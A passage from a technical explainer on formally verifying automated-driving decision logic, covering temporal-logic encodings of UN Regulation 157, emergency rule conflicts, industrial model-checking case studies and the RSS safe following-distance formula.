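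The rules for handover can be written as three formulas. In these, `demand` is true at the moment the system starts asking the driver to take over, `mrm` is true at the moment it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, and `off` is true when the driver has switched the system off by taking control.

- The warning escalates within four seconds unless the handover has ended: □(demand ⇒ ◇≤4 (escalated ∨ mrm ∨ off)).
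- The minimal risk manoeuvre does not start within the first ten seconds unless there is a severe failure: □(demand ⇒ □<10 (mrm ⇒ severe_failure)).
- If the driver does not take control, the manoeuvre starts: □(demand ⇒ ◇(mrm ∨ off)).

The last formula has no deadline because the paragraph on unanswered demands sets only an earliest start, at ten seconds. A car that escalates its warning on time and then keeps driving for ten minutes therefore satisfies all three formulas. Elsewhere, the regulation addresses this for planned events, such as a motorway exit, by requiring the demand to come early enough for the car to be at a standstill before the event. For unplanned events, such as missing lane markings, it requires a demand upon detection. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk still applies, but an engineer who wants a deadline has to choose one.

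The regulation is far more exact about a car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision is measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres beyond the lane marking. If the ego vehicle continues at the same speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, the gap shrinks by 0.35v + v²/12 metres, and dividing this distance by v gives the threshold.

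| Closing speed | Time to collision above which the system must avoid contact | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 48.9 m |

Two further conditions apply. The sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and the other car must keep its speed. As a formula:

□((cut_in ∧ visible ∧ keeps_speed ∧ TTC > v/12 + 0.35) ⇒ (¬contact W over))

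Here TTC is the time to collision, and `¬contact W over` means there is no contact at least until the episode is over. The condition `keeps_speed` depends on what the other driver does later, which the decision logic cannot determine when it has to act. If the other driver cuts in and then brakes, the condition is false, so the formula is true even if the cars collide.

Another paragraph requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. A driver who cuts in close and then brakes hard therefore falls outside both rules, so proving both exact properties would not cover one of the more dangerous situations on a motorway. The only remaining duty is to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would, with some models of human performance in an annex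 as guidance.

Some of the regulation's limits are not absolute. During a minimal risk manoeuvre the car must slow down "with an aim" of staying at or below 4 m/s², and it may exceed this for very short periods to rouse the driver, or in a severe failure. The obvious invariant, □(mrm_active ⇒ deceleration ≤ 4), is thus stricter than the law. The regulation's definitions also conflict. Any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which is defined as a response to an imminent collision. A car with a severe failure that brakes at 6 m/s² on an empty road seems to comply with the paragraph on minimal risk manoeuvres while performing an emergency manoeuvre with no imminent collision. A lawyer would overlook this conflict, but it produces a counterexample in a model built on the literal definitions.

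The regulation sets numerical braking limits for ordinary lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, but not for emergency swerves. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3.0 m/s². In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the limit is 3.7 m/s². For an emergency swerve, the regulation requires only that the other vehicle need not "unmanageably decelerate". The verification team therefore has to choose a limit itself, and its proof will be about that limit.

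### The next UN rules leave more to the manufacturer

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. The planned UN rules on automated driving systems are much broader. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within defined conditions, including those that may call on a driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which will bind the countries that apply it, such as the EU states and Japan, and a global technical regulation, which is a non-binding template for others, including the United States and China.

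Under the United Nations notification, countries can object to the UN Regulation until the end of January 2027, although UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. The regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption unless enough countries object.

The drafts offer few more formulas to copy. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record, they rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer must use it to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority reviews it. Regulators will also audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably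 foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech.

A proof about decision logic could serve as evidence in such a case, but the manufacturer would have to argue separately that the proved property amounts to careful driving (premise 2). This is probably better than a list of thresholds because someone has to defend the choice of property. However, it also gives manufacturers more room to choose properties that their vehicles happen to satisfy.

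### Handing over to a human

The taxi's red/orange property requires the agent to release control when it believes that the human is ready and that an unavoidable obstacle is ahead. Whether this is safe depends on how much time the human has.

At 50 km/h, a car reaches Regulation 157's 5 m/s² threshold for an imminent collision 19.3 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before a stationary obstacle. Full braking at 8 m/s² takes 12.1 metres, which leaves 7.2 metres, or half a second, before the brakes must be fully on. A human who takes over at the threshold has to notice the warning, understand the scene and brake fully in that time. If they take longer, the car hits an obstacle it could have avoided by itself.

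The car travels far during a handover, even when the driver is willing to take over. At 50 km/h it travels 14 metres in one second, more than it needs for the entire emergency stop. It travels 56 metres in the four seconds before the warning has to escalate, and 139 metres in the ten seconds before an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre may begin.

The belief that the human is ready is also weaker than its name suggests. Under the regulation, a system may treat the driver as available if at least two signs, such as blinking and a conscious head movement, have each confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 417 metres in that time. A driver can pass this test while watching a film. The regulation has a separate, stricter test for attentiveness, which includes whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead. An agent program with the single belief `human_controller_ready`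 cannot distinguish an available driver from an attentive one.

The property is not about safety, because a run that ends in a crash satisfies it as long as the right person is in charge at the moment of impact. It was still reasonable for a trial. The taxi's programmers can say that they followed trial guidance that made the test operator responsible, so an agent that kept control from a ready operator would have been taking the operator's decision. A test operator who watches the road throughout is also much better placed to take over than a passenger who has to look up from a screen.

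Regulation 157 avoids the problem by giving the emergency manoeuvre priority. When a collision is imminent, the system brakes or swerves by itself, and if the driver tries to switch it off, it may stay on until the danger has passed. The matching property is □(imminent ⇒ emergency_manoeuvre), which has no term for the driver. The taxi's second plan, which hands over without braking, would violate this property whenever an obstacle made a collision imminent.

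The new UN rules keep handover for some systems. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* distinguishes systems that do not need a human who can resume control from those that do. If that human does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' counterpart to the minimal risk condition.

### Stopping can be dangerous too

If the human cannot help, the vehicle's remaining option is to stop, but Brettin and colleagues argue that a stopped vehicle is not necessarily safe. The property "always, if the trip cannot continue, the vehicle comes to a standstill within t seconds" is therefore not enough to ensure safety. They use a definition from earlier work, in which a system is in a safe state if it poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition may still pose unreasonable risk, since it is only the best condition the vehicle could reach. They add that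 a system which stops the car without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up somewhere harmless.

Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. Under their assumptions, braking in a straight line after losing the connection could count as unsafe.

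A rough calculation shows why. Two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second apart. The rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 38 km/h. If the front car brakes at Regulation 157's 4 m/s², the rear car stops about five metres behind it. The property "at a standstill within two seconds" holds for the front car only when it brakes harder, so using that property to define safety would favour the decision that causes the crash.

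Where the car stops matters as well. To check Regulation 157's rule about the least risky stopping place, an engineer needs a model that includes the other places the car could have reached and the risk of each. The new UN rules are looser. According to a proposed text reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The text's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving on to the nearest parking spot. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out, in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the draft does not define an unsafe stopping location or require a manufacturer to report that a vehicle stopped in one.

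The danger can also grow after the stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, from a software error to flash ice. They argue that somebody then has to weigh the risk of staying put against the risk of moving off. The existing rules differ on who may end the stop. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1:2024, part of an international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. This requirement can be written as □(stopped ⇒ (¬moves W human_action)), where `stopped` means that the vehicle is in the minimal risk condition. The EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave once its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause has gone.

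If a driverless car stops in its lane because of fog and the fog then lifts, the EU rule allows the car to check itself and drive away. The ISO rule requires it to wait for a human, even though other vehicles in the lane are now moving at full speed. Regulation 157 also requires manual input, but it covers cars that already have a driver inside.

Kröger and Brettin also cite work that judges a minimal risk condition by a combination of how often vehicles perform the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and how readily somebody resolves the situation. Frequency is a property of a fleet over months. A formula about individual runs can require each stop to follow the rules, but a fleet may still be unacceptable if its cars make such stops on motorways every day. Engineers would need probabilities, in addition to the five patterns, to state a limit on frequency.

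### Breaking a traffic rule to avoid a person

Researchers have also translated parts of traffic law into logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work, which includes translations of German motorway rules on safe distances and overtaking, and of rules on right of way at junctions. Many of these translations use metric temporal logic, whose operators can have time limits. Because encoding an entire traffic code is hard, researchers often start with a subset, such as the motorway rules.

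In emergencies, these rules conflict. Suppose a person steps into the road ten metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h. Even if the brakes take effect immediately, the car needs 12 metres to stop and would hit the person at about 21 km/h. The car has room to steer into the empty lane on its left, but a solid line separates the lanes. The properties □¬hits_person and □¬crosses_solid_line are both sensible, but no decision here satisfies both. A model checker would therefore report that any decision logic violates at least one of them.

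Some planners enforce traffic rules so strictly that they hide any conflict between obeying a rule and avoiding a collision. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the applicable rules and removes manoeuvres that would break them. In a no-passing zone, for example, it disables lane changes for overtaking. If engineers extended this filter to evasive swerves, the car would brake towards a person even if the next lane were empty, and would still count as compliant.

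One remedy is to write the exception into the rule:

□(crosses_solid_line ⇒ (imminent ∧ ¬can_stop ∧ left_lane_clear))

This formula permits the swerve but does not require it. A car that stays in its lane and hits the person satisfies the formula, because it never crosses the line. The duty to swerve needs its own formula, □((imminent ∧ ¬can_stop ∧ left_lane_clear) ⇒ ◇≤t swerves), with t short enough for the swerve to work. Regulation 157 permits an evasive manoeuvre "when appropriate" and requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. It also requires the system to obey national traffic rules, so a literal translation still contains a contradiction wherever national law has no exception that allows crossing the solid line.

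Every new pair of rules may need another exception. Rulebooks, which Manas and colleagues also cover, replace the separate exceptions with a ranking. Avoiding a collision ranks above keeping to the lane, and a vehicle may break a lower rule to satisfy a higher one. It can therefore correctly leave its lane to avoid a person in the road, even if nobody foresaw that case. One version sorts all the rules into classes and ranks the classes, so that any two rules can be compared.

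With ranked rules, whether crossing the line is acceptable depends on what else the car could have done, so the checker needs the alternatives and their consequences as well as the actual run. A strict ranking can also be too rigid. If "keep 1.5 metres from pedestrians" outranks "do not cross a solid line", a car that would otherwise pass a pedestrian at 1.45 metres has to cross the line to gain five centimetres.

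Signal temporal logic offers a finer measure because it can give the degree to which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. For the pedestrian rule, the degree is the smallest distance during the run minus 1.5 metres, which here is −0.05 metres. The planner could then allow a trivial breach of an important rule. But the degree is in metres for a distance rule and kilometres per hour for a speed limit, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

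Neither a ranking nor a degree takes account of how the car got into trouble. If a car detected the person 100 metres away and did nothing, swerving across the line may later be its best remaining option, and the exception would excuse it. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to aim to avoid swerving out of its lane if the danger was already within its declared detection range before the collision became imminent. To check this, engineers have to include the earlier part of the run in the formula. The word "aim" is hard to formalise, but an absolute ban would be worse, because a car that had braked too late would have to hit the person rather than swerve.

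## Other road users in the model, and what checks of industrial code found

A model checker tests even a well-chosen property only against the runs in the model. On a motorway, other drivers shape most of those runs, so a proof's value depends heavily on premise 3, that the environment model covers what really happens. The clearest evidence of how such models work in practice comes from checks of software and designs at Bosch and Cariad, at BMW, and at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of driving software.

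### Decision logic and traffic take turns

Cars on a road respond to one another, unlike the grid taxi's obstacles, which never moved. Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, describes the decision logic and the other road users as a feedback loop, so engineers have to judge decisions by how the traffic develops over time. If the ego vehicle brakes, the gap in front grows and the gap behind shrinks, and its next decision has to take both changes into account.

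Closed-loop checking reproduces this loop. The environment model gives the decision logic the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, as if from the sensors, and the decision logic picks a manoeuvre. The environment model then moves the ego vehicle accordingly and makes one permitted move for every other car, which produces the next positions and speeds. A model checker checks all the permitted moves, whereas a simulator would choose only one for each car.

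The result depends on which moves the environment model permits. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and takes one second to begin braking at 8 m/s². If the model assumes that other drivers never brake harder than 3 m/s², the ego vehicle always stops in time and the checker reports success. On a real road, the driver ahead might also brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle would then need 86 metres to stop and have only 76. The following distance is too short, but the check misses this because the model excludes hard braking by other drivers.

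A model can also make other road users too hostile. If other cars may swerve into the lane one metre ahead and stop dead, the checker will find a crash whatever the engineers do to their code. Real faults are then hard to pick out among the unavoidable crashes. Klauck (2025), in *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots*, makes the same point about fairness assumptions, which exclude runs where one process waits forever for its turn. The checker can raise an alarm about a run that would never happen if the assumption is too weak, or miss a run that breaks the system if it is too strong.

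Krook concludes that a safety argument built on such assumptions places requirements on the vehicle's other components and on its surroundings. A manufacturer can enforce these requirements on its suppliers but not on other drivers.

### A motorway in one-second steps

König and colleagues applied closed-loop checking to the behaviour planner of a motorway driving system called Highway Pilot. Programmers changed the planner's code often, so a hand translation would soon have been out of date. The researchers therefore built a toolchain that reads the C++ code and a few tags in its comments, such as one that links the planner's variable `agent.v` to the environment model's `ego.v`. The toolchain translates the code in two stages into nuXmv's input language and joins it to the environment model. Programmers with no experience of model checking could update the tags after typical changes to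 the planner.

König and colleagues automatically translated an excerpt of production code, more than 1,000 lines long, that decides when to change to the faster lane. An automatic translation supports premise 1 better than a hand-made model does, but they acknowledge that full confidence would also require proving the translation correct.

The environment model is a straight motorway with three lanes in one direction. In each one-second step, every other car may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² and may also start a lane change. A car changing lanes first signals in its own lane, then crosses the marking. The length of each stage can vary within set limits, and the driver may abort during either stage and return. König and colleagues deliberately allowed much rougher lane changes than they would expect on most real roads.

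The planner receives a summary of this traffic, which gives the distance, speed and acceleration of the nearest car in front and the nearest car behind, in its own lane and each neighbouring lane. The summary covers at most six cars.

### Which crashes count

The researchers checked the invariant `!blamable_crash`, where the exclamation mark means "not". It holds if the ego vehicle's outline never overlaps the outline of a car in front of it. Crashes from behind don't count, because an inattentive driver can run into the ego vehicle however well it drives. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, also distinguishes crashes a vehicle causes from those it is only involved in.

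The rule is simple enough for a model checker, but it misplaces the blame for some collisions. If the ego vehicle moves into a lane five metres ahead of a much faster car, that car may hit it from behind, and the invariant still holds. It also holds if the ego vehicle brakes fully for no reason and the driver behind cannot stop. A verification team would have to add separate properties for both cases, such as Regulation 157's limit on how hard a following vehicle may have to brake because of a lane change.

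### The car behind the lead car

nuXmv found that the invariant was false and returned a counterexample of seven snapshots, one second apart. Seven other cars appear in it, though two are enough to produce the fault.

In the sixth snapshot, the ego vehicle is travelling at 9 m/s behind a lead car doing 13 m/s. The lead car is moving towards the middle lane but is still partly in the ego vehicle's lane. Further ahead, another car has slowed to 8 m/s and is braking hard. The planner's summary includes only one car in front per lane, in this case the lead car. As the lead car speeds up and pulls away, the planner treats the road as clearing. The ego vehicle accelerates to 11 m/s and hits the braking car, which has just stopped.

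The vehicle accelerated in an emergency that required it to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² from 9 m/s would have stopped it in about five metres, but it covered ten metres in that second. The information about the braking car was lost between the sensing software and the decision. The sensors were not at fault, since the model assumes perfect perception.

Adding a second car to the summary would not solve the problem. König and colleagues point out that for any fixed number n of cars in the summary, there could be a row of n + 1 cars, with the furthest stationary and the others moving out of the lane one after another. They conclude that the ego vehicle has to keep enough distance to brake in time even in the worst case.

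### Two cars merging into one lane

The other counterexample begins with the ego vehicle stationary in the right-hand lane. One second later, it is doing 2 m/s and decides to move to the middle lane. It signals for two seconds before it starts to move over, while the middle lane appears free. Meanwhile, a car in the left-hand lane is also changing to the middle lane. The planner's summary omits this car because it covers only the neighbouring lanes. When the ego vehicle moves across, the two collide.

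The other driver behaves strangely in this run, slowing from 35 m/s to 4 m/s in four seconds while changing lanes. But the blind spot would matter just as much if two cars were travelling side by side at 100 km/h with an empty lane between them. König and colleagues concede that the other driver could also have avoided the crash, but regard the ego vehicle as at least partly to blame. They suggest that the planner could cancel a lane change more flexibly, or that its summary could include cars crossing into the neighbouring lane from the far side.

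The researchers replayed both counterexamples in a simulator with the full driving software, and both faults occurred there too. They believe ordinary testing would also have found the faults, but with considerably more effort. To get two different counterexamples from the same version of the planner, they had to prohibit the ego vehicle from changing lanes in one of the checks. Otherwise, nuXmv keeps returning essentially the same crash until someone fixes its cause, which is a problem when the fix takes weeks.

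The real planner's code is confidential, so König and colleagues also wrote a mock planner of about 100 lines that reproduces both faults. After they fixed the faults, nuXmv proved that the mock planner never causes a blamable crash in the model. The mock planner, the environment model and the toolchain are public in *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"* (2023), so others can repeat this proof, change the planner or check other properties, but they cannot repeat the checks of the real planner.

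### Why some searches took minutes and others days

If each car can choose from 15 accelerations every second, two other cars have 225 combinations of moves each second, even without lane changes. Over six seconds, that gives about 130 trillion possible sequences. Four cars have 50,625 combinations each second, and ten have 577 billion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking.

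nuXmv avoids listing the sequences. In a bounded search, it looks for a crash after exactly k steps by trying to satisfy one long formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

As before, I describes the starting states, T the permitted steps, and P the property. The other cars' accelerations are unknowns in this formula. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a counterexample. If it finds none, the tool tries a larger k. The crash with the hidden car appears at k = 6.

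An unbounded search has to settle the question for every k. One common method is to look for a formula Inv, called an inductive invariant, that meets three conditions:

- Inv is true in every starting state.
- If Inv is true in a state, it is true in all the states that can follow.
- Wherever Inv is true, the property P is true.

The first two conditions imply that Inv holds in every reachable state, and the third then proves the property. The property itself seldom works as Inv. For example, "the ego vehicle is not touching a car in front" is true when the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s one metre behind a stationary car, but false a moment later. The tool therefore has to find a stronger formula that relates the speeds, distances and lane changes of all the cars, and this gets harder with each added car.

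König and colleagues report these average times for the real planner:

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | about 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 5 minutes or less | none reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | none reported |

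The engineers were willing to wait about two minutes for a check of each code change, four hours for a nightly check, and five days or more before a release. By these standards, bounded searches with up to four other cars are fast enough for everyday use.

The average figures make unbounded search look better than it is because they leave out runs that the researchers had to abort. They include only two runs with three cars and one with four. With that many cars, unbounded searches had often run for days or weeks without finishing. Every run in the table ended by finding a crash, so the table doesn't show how long it would take to prove that a corrected version of the real planner is free of such crashes.

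It is also unclear how many cars a proof would need to include. Going beyond two had revealed no new faults, and the highest estimates within the project were four or five. However, the planner's summary has places for six cars, so a model with four never fills all of them. A proof based on such a model would not cover faults that appear only when the ego vehicle is boxed in on every side.

### When a bounded search is enough

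A bounded search that finds no violation of an invariant proves that the invariant holds, provided the bound is large enough to cover every reachable state. The toy controller from the first section can get from A to B in one step, and to C and D in two, so a search of up to two steps is enough. The number of steps needed to cover every reachable state is called the system's diameter, and it is very hard to compute for a large system.

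*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) examines a BMW design for handling failures in part of the vehicle. The car has a primary control system and a backup. When a computer, a data connection or a power supply fails, the arbitration logic has to switch from normal operation to the right one of three fallback modes within a set time. Fritzsch and colleagues wanted to show that it does this after any single failure and after any two failures in either order. With 42 kinds of failure, they counted 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 cases.

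Here the environment model describes failures instead of traffic. The specification did not fully define how two failures could combine, so the team agreed on assumptions. A failure may begin at any time and last any length of time, but it occurs only once per run, so the model does not cover a loose connector that cuts out repeatedly. The model also runs all the computers in step, although the real ones take turns. Fritzsch and colleagues warn that it could therefore miss faults caused by the order in which the computers act.

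Exhaustive searches ran out of memory or took so long that the team stopped them after several hours. A bounded search of 70 steps handled all 1,806 cases in about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so each run covers 0.7 seconds. The team argued that the system finishes starting up after 15 steps and settles again after each change of mode, so a longer run should reveal nothing new. The argument is plausible but unproven, and Fritzsch and colleagues admit that their choice of bound may make the results unsound.

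### Emergencies that the motorway model leaves out

The most important assumption for emergencies in the model by König and colleagues is a limit on the other cars. They may behave badly, but they may never create a situation in which the ego vehicle could not avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The researchers used nuXmv to prove that the model meets this condition. Without some such limit, no planner could avoid every crash in the model.

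As a result, only the ego vehicle's own earlier mistakes can make a collision unavoidable in this model. A property that begins "if other drivers have made a collision unavoidable" would therefore be vacuously true, whatever the planner does. The model also excludes emergencies that only a swerve can resolve, such as the earlier case of a person who steps into the road too close for the car to stop.

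The assumption is demanding, though, when braking can prevent a collision. Suppose another car cuts in 50 km/h slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its speed. Immediate full braking avoids a collision if the gap is at least 12.1 metres, so the planner has to avoid one at any such gap. Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid the collision only if the gap is more than 20.9 metres. A planner that passed the check would therefore also avoid collisions at gaps between 12.1 and 20.9 metres, provided that the real car can brake as hard and as promptly as the model assumes.

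Real traffic can also be worse than in the model. In the model, no car slows by more than 8 m/s in a second, but a real car that crashes into a stationary lorry stops within a metre or two, leaving the driver behind much less room than hard braking would. Such crashes happen in motorway pile-ups, and the model doesn't cover them even if sensors are perfect and the road is dry.

König and colleagues also acknowledge that the one-second steps are a limitation. The steps were fine enough to reveal real faults, but the researchers say that claiming correctness would require a closer look at the step length. In general, a model that compares positions only once a second can miss a collision. A car doing 30 m/s might be 12 metres behind a stationary car at one step and 18 metres past it at the next, so the model never compares their positions while they overlap. The model then needs an extra condition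 to detect that one car has passed through the other.

König and colleagues explain why no simplified environment model can serve every purpose. A proof of safety carries over to the road only if the model permits everything that can really happen, but the model must permit nothing more if every counterexample is to be a real fault. They chose to err towards permitting too much, because engineers can expose a false alarm by replaying it in a simulator but cannot replay a proof. They did not investigate how far they had succeeded, and the assumption of perfect sensing makes the model permit too little, since it excludes every crash that begins with a perception error. They call it "currently unclear" what a proof in the model means for the real system.

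### A lane change to the wrong side

An environment model does not always need to include traffic. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) checked a Zenuity component that manages the stages of a lane change. At every cycle, a higher-level planner requests a change to the left, a change to the right, or no change. The component tracks the manoeuvre's progress and sends commands to the software that computes the path.

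An earlier study had found a fault in it. In some circumstances, the vehicle could signal right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left once the right-hand lane was clear. A driver alongside on the left would have had no warning, and the vehicle would not have checked that side before moving. Selvaraj and colleagues used the fault to compare three verification methods. They required any lane change to be to the side the vehicle had signalled.

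They first translated the code by hand from MATLAB into a state machine for a tool called Supremica. They added a dead-end state, which the model enters if it completes a lane change to a side other than the one signalled, and used Supremica to check whether the model could get stuck there. The combined model had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica took less than a second to find that the model could get stuck, and returned a counterexample of 43 events.

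They also translated the code into TLA+, a language for describing systems in logic. Its model checker, TLC, tested this invariant:

¬(state = finished ∧ signalled side ≠ side of lane change)

TLC also found a violation, in five steps compared with Supremica's 43 events. The difference is partly because a TLA+ step can cover a whole function, while the Supremica model represents reading an input, assigning a value and testing a condition as separate events. TLC also searched breadth-first, trying all shorter runs before longer ones. Five steps are easier to read for a programmer looking for the cause, but the 43 events show more of what happened in between.

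For the third method, the researchers rewrote the component in SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. They attached conditions to each procedure that had to hold before and after it ran. The tool proved most of these conditions automatically but could not prove a few, including the one about the signalled side. A failed proof may mean that the code is wrong or that the programmer has not supplied enough intermediate conditions. The results from the other tools suggest that the code was wrong, but SPARK's output alone could not show which explanation was correct. SPARK was better suited to ruling out errors that crash a program, such as division by zero. Checking for these errors in the other two models would have made them much more complicated.

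The search was fast because the environment in the Supremica model was small. It consists only of a request that may take any of three values at each cycle, and it contains no cars. Selvaraj and colleagues advise against adding traffic to the model of such a component, since it would enlarge the search without helping the check. They could have reduced the model further by assuming that the planner never changes its request during a lane change, but they would then have had to show that the planner behaves this way even when a hazard appears halfway through the manoeuvre.

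### Finding faults and proving their absence

These industrial checks provide much stronger evidence of faults than of safety. Engineers can replay a counterexample on the real software, so they lose little time if the environment model was wrong. Because a proof covers all runs, a single false assumption can invalidate it without anyone noticing. König and colleagues say their main aim was to cover more unsafe scenarios than test drives and simulation do, not yet to argue for absolute correctness.

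Testing runs the actual software, but it leaves gaps of its own. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, a driving system in commercial use, by fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied test cases and uses the results to choose further ones. They analysed the planner's code to work out which sequences of scenes it could go through, and combined these with different behaviours of other vehicles. Their tests ran 83.63% of the planner's functions and triggered 63.22% of the outcomes of its yes-or-no decisions. Some of the remaining outcomes may be impossible, but the tests cannot show which.

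Krook cites an estimate that a vehicle would have to drive 255 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver in the United States. Engineers might have to start again after changing the software. A bounded check of the changed planner takes a few minutes, so it can catch some new faults before the next test drive.

In July 2025, Klauck, who had worked on the Highway Pilot study, still presented it as her example of model checking in industry. She attributed its success to the automatic extraction of the model from production code and to the close fit with the programmers' usual tools. One lesson she drew from two projects is that the models themselves need to be validated.

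Two other members of that team have since used a formal environment model to generate tests. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) examined driving software that relies on machine learning, including neural networks. The Highway Pilot toolchain is mostly unsuitable for such software. They give the model checker a property they expect to be false, such as "no car ever cuts in from the left while another brakes ahead", and the counterexample is a traffic scenario in which this happens. Their framework fills in details such as the time of day and runs the scenario in the driving simulator CARLA, while a monitor checks whether the vehicle behaves safely.

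The monitor also checks whether the simulated traffic followed the planned scenario. If it did and the vehicle crashed, the engineers have found a relevant failure. If the traffic did something else, the environment model may be too imprecise and need revision, even if nothing crashed. A proof inside the model could not reveal this, because it involves no comparison with anything outside the model.

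## Whether the manoeuvre can succeed in time

Even with every relevant car in the model, decision logic can choose the right manoeuvre too late. Premise 4, that the vehicle can carry out the manoeuvre in time, depends on distance, speed and tyre grip. These vary continuously, and models with a few distinct states, like the toy controller's, can leave them out. To support the premise, engineers calculate how much room a manoeuvre needs, then prove that the vehicle always starts it while it still has that much room.

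### A following distance for the worst case

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) includes a formula for the gap a car needs behind another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. RSS is therefore meant only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It expresses five rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

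The following distance comes from the rule against hitting someone from behind. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle is accelerating. The ego vehicle keeps accelerating until its response time is over, then brakes. The gap is safe if the ego vehicle still stops behind the lead car.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | speed of the ego vehicle | 30 m/s |
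| v₂ | speed of the lead car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | response time before the ego vehicle brakes | 0.5 s |
| A | hardest acceleration of the ego vehicle during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | weakest braking of the ego vehicle afterwards | 5 m/s² |
| B | hardest braking of the lead car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the ego vehicle travels v₁ρ + ½Aρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + Aρ. Braking to a halt from that speed takes another (v₁ + Aρ)²/2b. The lead car travels v₂²/2B before it stops, and this distance counts in the ego vehicle's favour. The smallest safe gap is therefore

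d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½Aρ² + (v₁ + Aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B)

With the example values, d = 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 − 56.3, or about 58 metres. At 30 m/s a car covers this in just under two seconds.

The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough if the lead car brakes harder than the ego vehicle (B greater than b). Once the lead car is slower, it stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped and is smallest at the end. If an engineer swaps the two braking values, the formula returns zero and would allow the ego vehicle to drive at 108 km/h with its bumper touching the lead car, even though it would hit that car during its response time.

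In RSS, a gap shorter than d is dangerous, and the ego vehicle must make the "proper response". It may take up to ρ seconds to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead. They divide the drive into stretches, each beginning with a safe gap. When the gap becomes dangerous, it has only just fallen to d, which is defined to leave enough room for the proper response. No stretch therefore contains a collision, however long the drive.

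This proof considers the ego vehicle and one other car at a time. With ten cars nearby, the ego vehicle calculates ten limits on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. Extra traffic therefore doesn't cause the explosion that slowed nuXmv's searches. But the method depends on the choice of rules. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, one rule could require it to accelerate while another required it to brake.

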